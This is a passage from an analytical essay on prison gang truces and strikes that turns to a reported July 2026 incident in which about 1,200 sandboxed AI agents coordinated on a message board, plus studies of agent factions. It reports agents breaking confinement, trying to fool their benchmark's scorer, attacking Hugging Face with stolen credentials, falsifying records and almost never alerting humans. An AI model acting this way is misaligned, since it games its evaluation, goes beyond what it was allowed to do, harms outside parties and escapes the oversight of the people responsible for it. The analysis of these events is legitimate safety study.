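The official counts offer a rough test of the coercion charge. Well over half the men who refused food at the start resumed eating before they had missed nine meals, and nearly all were eating again within weeks. If gangs had used threats to make men starve, most would probably have held out longer. The figures fit a token refusal better, though fear could have led some men to join for a day. Whatever their motives, the leaders were asking for limits on solitary confinement that would also protect prisoners who belonged to no gang. Even if Beard was right about who organised the strike, he may have been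 wrong to treat this as an answer to its demands.

### Whether the truce lasted

Early reports were hopeful. *Calls For Peace Spark Widespread Interest* (Haines, 2013), in the prisoners' own newspaper, quoted the law professor Sharon Dolovich, who said an end to racial hostility would be "transformative" because some prisoners violently enforced unnecessary rules of separation. She was describing what might happen if prisoners obeyed the agreement. *Day of Peace Event 'Like a Day in the Park'* (Haines, 2015) contrasted a relaxed celebration on San Quentin's yard that April with 2006, when the prison had a race riot and constant lockdowns. But San Quentin had unusually many classes and volunteers, and six of the nine years between the riot and the celebration came before the truce.

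Prisoners elsewhere kept fighting. San Francisco Bay View's *Calipatria riots need to cease and unity needs to spread* appealed to prisoners on three yards to stop rioting between racial groups and honour the agreement. Castaneda had reported unbroken unity in Calipatria's segregation unit. Men in separate cells apparently found the truce easier to keep than men who met on a yard every day.

On 12 August 2015, exactly three years after the date on the agreement, prisoners at California State Prison, Sacramento, killed Hugo Pinell. He was 71, had helped to slit guards' throats during a failed escape from San Quentin in 1971, and had recently left solitary confinement. Camon says members of a white gang stabbed him, and KQED reports that a riot involving about 70 men followed. Pinell had spoken for solidarity across racial lines, so his death looked like an attack on the truce. His lawyer thought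 that almost every group in prison had targeted him because of his notoriety, which would make a racial motive less clear.

Later disputes also involved groups that the agreement covered badly or not at all. From about 2018 the department began merging ordinary yards with the protective yards where informers and gang dropouts lived. The agreement had included a warning to prisoners about these men, and fights followed at several prisons. Officials also tried to return feuding Hispanic groups to shared yards. San Francisco Bay View's *Torture in Corcoran* describes men in one unit going on hunger strike over a months-long lockdown and accusing staff of organising new gladiator fights. Staff may have been trying to end a separation that could not continue for ever, but prisoners who remembered the 1990s had reason to suspect a worse motive.

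Skarbek was more favourable in 2024, saying that California's gangs had adopted what they called a "good-neighbor policy", with less tension between racial groups and less gang warfare than in the 1990s and early 2000s. He linked the change to realignment, a reform that from October 2011 sent many people convicted of lesser crimes to county jails instead of state prisons. He had also heard that gangs were becoming more important in the jails, whose populations had grown.

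He called this casual observation and had not studied California closely for some years. If he is right, it's still hard to tell how much the truce contributed, because realignment began only a year earlier and both should have reduced violence between races. The agreement also covered the jails, so if gangs grew stronger where the population rose and weaker where it fell, crowding probably mattered more than the leaders' instructions. A count of assaults between men of different races, before and after October 2012, would be much better evidence, but the department doesn't seem to have published one. Total violence is a poor substitute because it includes attacks between men of the same race.

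Reports since then have not settled the question. In 2025 officials restricted movement on high-security yards at a number of prisons, citing a rise in violence, though that violence may not have been racial. The Marshall Project (2026), writing about a series of portraits of men who had lived in the Pelican Bay SHU, recalled how isolation had produced a multiracial coalition. The settlement that freed the coalition's leaders from the Short Corridor also scattered them among the state's prisons, so any new leaders who want to renew the agreement would have to do so without living side by side.

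### Strikes in Georgia and Alabama, and across the country

Other states had nothing quite like the Collective, and prisoners there organised with smuggled phones. In December 2010 Black, white and Hispanic men at several prisons in Georgia refused to leave their cells for work, after agreeing on a date by text message. Georgia paid nothing for most prison jobs, and wages were among the strikers' first demands. Officials had heard of the plan and locked down four prisons, which again made it hard to tell who was striking and who was locked in. The strike lasted about a week. Prisoners said guards had beaten some of them, and investigators later arrested several officers over an attack on one man.

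Phones let the organisers reach prisoners without the permission of a few men at the top, but they did not necessarily weaken gangs. Wardens told Skarbek that phones were "an unstoppable force" that undermined their attempts to suppress gang activity, because leaders could now easily keep track of their men. Phones can also help gang leaders collect debts.

The Free Alabama Movement, which prisoners had founded to protest against unpaid work, joined an outside labour group in calling a national strike for 9 September 2016, the anniversary of the Attica uprising. Organisers estimated that about 24,000 prisoners took part, but many prison systems reported no strike at all. There was no independent count, and each side had an interest in its own version. Prisoners at Holman prison in Alabama refused to work, and a group of guards there also failed to turn up for a shift that month. Useem and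 Kimball would have seen this as a sign of a failing administration.

The next national strike, in 2018, grew out of that April's riot at Lee Correctional Institution in South Carolina. The prisoners' group Jailhouse Lawyers Speak blamed officials for housing rival gangs together and called on prisoners everywhere to protest. According to The Berkeley High Jacket's *Local Groups Unite for Prison Strikes* (2018), the strike was to run from 21 August, the anniversary of Nat Turner's slave rebellion, to the anniversary of Attica. Men could refuse work or food, hold sit-ins, or stop buying from the prison shop. Having several ways to take part made the strike easier to join, but it also made it harder to tell who had joined. There are no reliable figures on race for either national strike.

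Alabama's strike of September 2022 was harder for officials to deny. Prisoners stopped work at most of the state's major prisons, which relied on them to cook, clean and wash clothes, usually for no pay. Their demands mainly concerned long sentences and a parole board that by then refused nearly everyone. Staff cancelled weekend visits and served two cold meals a day. Officials said they lacked kitchen workers, while strikers accused them of using hunger to force men back to work. Governor Kay Ivey called the demands unreasonable, and the strike faded after about three weeks without the prisoners winning their demands.

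The Alabama strikers had more immediate leverage than the men at Pelican Bay, who had no jobs to refuse. The Alabama men also had a stronger practical reason to organise across race, since a kitchen can stay open if men of one race keep cooking. The state's parole decisions gave them a shared grievance, much as indeterminate sentences had at Folsom. But officials could respond by making meals worse for everyone, and the strikers were unpaid, lived in crowded dormitories and had no strike fund.

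## Confined populations of AI agents

Officials at Pelican Bay isolated the supposed gang leaders, but the men organised anyway. Something similar happened in July 2026 among AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools for tasks that take many steps. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was testing tens of thousands of agents in sandboxes, computing environments meant to be closed off. The isolation failed, and about 1,200 agents began exchanging messages.

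No other confined group of agents this large has been studied so closely. The agents were all under similar restrictions, and nobody had told them to organise.

### The July 2026 message board

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did between 8 and 13 July. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI analysing about 1,300 records of agents' runs, including the reasoning the models wrote before acting, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other.

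The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each had to break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a piece of data as proof. The test designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks are unintentionally impossible. An agent stuck on one of these posted a request for ideas where other agents could find it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

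The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers without solving the tasks. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would fail any agent that hadn't used the specified flaw, so they spent most of their time trying to fool that scorer. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI ran no such check.

The agent that started the board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. About ten hours later, a second agent arrived with the same task and a much larger computing budget, and the first agent shared its notes. OpenAI redacted part of the second agent's name, so the investigators call it PHASEONE[big]. PHASEONE[big] wrote that it should find a way to delegate and "not own everything". It sent other agents hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted an assignment often passed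 part of it on. Nine of 30 randomly sampled runs had received work that traced back to PHASEONE[big].

The agents also made rules to keep out of each other's way, using words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP. When the agent in charge of a shared file stopped answering, a teammate looked up what others had done in that position, announced a countdown, and took over after nobody objected. Other agents used the rules carelessly or ignored them. One allowed about 40 seconds for a veto before going ahead with a risky plan, and another agent complained that somebody had overwritten its work despite a HOLD.

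On 11 July an agent found a way into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hundreds of agents stopped their other work to join the attack, and new coordinators divided the work among them. About 700 eventually took part, including more than 90 percent of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours.

### Agents that gave up their own runs

Some experiments that could help the group required an agent to risk failing its own task. PHASEONE[big] appointed recruiters to find agents whose budgets were nearly spent and persuade them to volunteer. Recruiters could put the most pressure on agents that had already seen a forbidden answer. The group called these agents "poisoned" and assumed the scorer would fail them whatever they did.

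One volunteer promised to report back after its experiment, but its record ends immediately afterwards. The others warned each other not to repeat the test. A coordinator told another volunteer to proceed only if it accepted "permadeath", a gaming term for a death that can't be undone. A third agent agreed to an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. It decided to keep its promise after another agent told it the result would "save hundreds", but the investigators couldn't confirm that it went through with the experiment.

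An agent known as 49903 was more cautious. It had proposed one of these kinds of experiment, and several other agents had tried it. When its own turn came, it calculated that the risk of failing was too high for such a small benefit and cancelled the experiment minutes before submitting its answer, much like a prisoner who leaves the risk of a strike to others. But the investigators saw no general pattern of agents using others' work while contributing nothing.

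Dissent was rare. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, but nearly all of them carried on. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found one agent that judged the attack malicious and refused to join, and another that wouldn't delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but went on using stolen credentials. When an agent asked the board whether it could email a researcher for access to some data, another vetoed this because it would mean manipulating a real person. The first agent obeyed, though it had already ignored the limits that humans set on its task.

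### A shared task without a shared grievance

The investigators had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives. The model found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or other agents' records, and 21 wanted to help their peers. For about 60 percent, the main motive was to understand the scorer. The investigators concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored, and much less to steal answers.

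The agents therefore shared a task, but there is no sign that they shared a grievance. The investigators report no demands or complaints to OpenAI about confinement. Prisoners at Attica and Pelican Bay wanted the authorities to treat them differently, whereas the agents wanted a passing result from the authority testing them and cooperated to cheat for it.

The agents resemble the rebels at Attica less than they do the boys in Sherif's experiment, who pulled a truck together because neither group could move it alone. But the groups of boys had been hostile to each other beforehand and the agents had not, so the agents' cooperation is little evidence of whether a joint task can reconcile rival groups.

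An agent given an impossible task had no legitimate way to succeed on its own, much as the prisoners in the BBC Prison Study lost their chance of promotion. These agents were usually the ones that looked for a way to cheat, and in doing so they found the other agents. Social identity theory would predict that they would turn against those in charge, but they only looked for another way to pass.

These findings warrant caution. The records were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to read most of them. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* reports that one researcher jokingly called the process a "slop-vestigation". The model made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. Copies of it had taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them.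 They had no time to check the classification of motives carefully.

The investigators think they had records of just over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board during those days, but agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of those records. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the investigators' report. The investigators say this left out nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

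The investigators did not study how training had produced this behaviour. OpenAI reports that the main model involved, which it never meant to release, had been trained to persist and to work with other agents. Copies of this model made up about 95 percent of the agents in the attack. OpenAI was training it around May, when agents in training had already begun leaving each other notes asking for files, so it may have learned then that other agents could be useful. Confinement gave the July agents a reason to look for each other, but we can't tell how many would have cooperated without this training.

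### Labels that divide agents

Wijk and colleagues describe quarrels over shared tools, but no split between the two models that took part. Experiments from September 2026 suggest a possible reason. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues found that agents divided into factions only when they could see labels.

The researchers put 9, 12 or 25 agents together, using models from up to five families, such as Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. In one game the agents had to agree on a leader by a three-quarters majority. In the other they voted to remove members, by roughly a two-thirds majority, until only a few were left. In each round every agent cast a vote and sent it, with a short message, to two others of its choice. The group won or lost together, and no agent gained anything by favouring its own family.

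Some groups saw no labels, some saw each agent's true family, and some saw shuffled labels. To look for factions, the researchers counted how often an agent's next vote matched the vote another agent had just sent it. A program then sorted the agents into clusters that tended to agree, and the researchers scored how well the clusters matched the labels. A score of about 0 means the two are unrelated, and 1 means they match exactly. The table gives the scores for groups with equal numbers of agents from each family.

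| What the agents saw | Choosing a leader, 9 agents | Choosing a leader, 25 agents | Removing members, 9 agents | Removing members, 25 agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No labels | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| True families | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| Shuffled families | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.69 | 0.59 |

The agents grouped by label even when the label was false, so they can't mainly have been recognising their own family's style of writing. Labels such as "teal" and "coral" also produced factions. In the cooperative games, labels reduced the success rate from 96 to 81 percent, and labelled groups wrote 55 percent more text on average before deciding.

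It is too early to call this loyalty. An agent that has to pick a leader from a list of strangers has little information, and a label may simply be the easiest way to choose. Skarbek's explanation of why prisoners group by race is similar. The removal game may also have encouraged factions by accident, because it ended when the number of survivors fell to the starting size of the smallest family. With three families of three, keeping one family and removing the other two was an obvious way to win. The leadership game had no such rule, and factions still appeared in it, though they were weaker.

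Other experiments find that agents favour their own group. In *Truth or Tribe* (2026), agents given personas accepted wrong answers much more often from peers with a similar identity, and the effect grew with the complexity of the problems. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) draws on Henri Tajfel's minimal-group experiments, in which people divide rewards between members of two meaningless groups and tend to favour their own. Del Giudice and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that agents can show the same bias when someone tells them who is "us" and who is "them". If agents saw themselves as "us" and humans as "them", the division would correspond to the one between prisoners and staff.

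None of this shows how harsh treatment affects agents. *I Want to Break Free!* (Campedelli and colleagues, 2024), an early study modelled on Zimbardo's Stanford experiment, ran 2,000 conversations between a guard agent and a prisoner agent to study persuasion and abusive behaviour. But each conversation had only one prisoner, so prisoners could not join together or betray each other. The models' training data probably also included accounts of the Stanford experiment, so their behaviour may have imitated those accounts. Del Giudice and colleagues used enough agents for factions to form, but varied the labels, not how the agents were treated.

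### How far the prison findings apply

The 1,200 agents do not seem to have developed a community responsibility system, in which groups answer for their members, probably because they had no debts to collect. They usually gave information away, and the investigators found very few explicit trades. Governance theory might predict such a system because there were about 719,000 possible pairs of agents, and they had only a few days to learn which others were reliable.

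The agents needed to know who was giving an order. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing messages with digital keys that others couldn't forge. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages, though at least one agent obeyed a signed order without checking the signature. Because a signature identifies an individual, the agents could tell who was who without sorting themselves into groups, whereas a California prisoner has no equally reliable way to identify a stranger on the yard.

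The names on the board, many of them taken from task numbers, didn't reveal an agent's model family. Agents with identical tasks formed teams, but also worked on large projects with agents that had other tasks. This fits what Del Giudice and colleagues found about groups without labels. However, about 95 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of one model, so they might not have split even if the names had shown each agent's model family.

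Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding labels so that agents will cooperate better. In July, however, agents cooperated when nobody wanted them to. That might tempt a developer to keep them divided, as some prison officials have done with prisoners. No one has tested whether visible labels would have slowed the attack, and they would make agents worse at the work they are supposed to do together.

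During the July attack, nobody held a whole group of agents responsible for one member's offence. Afterwards, OpenAI shut down every workload that used the main model's family. This resembles California's old practice of locking down every prisoner of one race, but it is much easier to justify because copies of a model share the training that shaped their behaviour. What one copy does is therefore evidence about the rest, whereas a Black prisoner's attack on a guard is no evidence about another Black prisoner. The shutdown also came too late to affect how the July agents treated each other. Researchers could test the effect of group punishment by changing Del Giudice's games so that every agent with the same label is penalised for one agent's mistake.

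Almost none of the agents considered alerting humans. The investigators found between three and six that did, and none of them went through with it. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their job, or saw no easy way to do it and didn't look for one. Officials in New Mexico had destroyed trust among prisoners by pressing them to inform, but OpenAI didn't know about the attack and put no such pressure on the agents. So we don't know how well the agents' cooperation would have survived an offer to reward the first one to report the others.

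Communication mattered in both settings but worked much faster among the agents. The men in the Short Corridor talked for years before they agreed on a truce, while agents on the board often understood very short messages at once. The investigators suggest this may be because the agents were copies of the same or similar models doing similar work. Most of the agents already had the same goal, whereas rival prisoners first have to find out whether they share one.

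Like a shot-caller, PHASEONE[big] gave orders and appointed others to carry them out. But the investigators describe persuasion and vetoes, not punishments for disobedience. Its power seems to have come from its large budget, the notes it inherited, and other agents' willingness to take instructions, which may have been a result of training. Early on 12 July the main coordinators of the attack stopped running, and activity on the board fell sharply. Many ordinary agents stopped at the same moment, so the drop can't show how much the others depended on the coordinators.

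A prison gang lasts because its members stay for years and can't easily leave. The agents ran for a few days at most, but the first agent passed its notes to a successor, and after 13 July a later group rediscovered the board and took up the signatures. Agents may therefore develop lasting rules even if no individual runs for long. No one has watched a population of agents for months, so we don't know whether they would also develop lasting feuds.

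The biggest obstacle to comparing the agents with prisoners is that the agents' aims came from training. A prisoner arrives with his own interests and usually wants to be free, whereas an agent tries to pass a test because a developer trained it to complete tasks. Training may also explain why it helps its peers. For 1,200 people with separate lives to cooperate, they have to set aside other loyalties, which copies of one model hardly have. When agents followed leaders with different tasks, this may therefore be weaker evidence of a common identity than it would be among prisoners.

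There is also no settled evidence that confinement is a hardship for an agent. The agents wrote of sacrifice, and one paused for an "emotional check" before agreeing to end its run, but they had learned to write from people and would probably use such words whether or not they felt anything. A prisoner on hunger strike gives up food and may die, whereas all we know an agent loses by ending its run early is its chance to pass. We therefore can't yet apply deprivation theory to agents.
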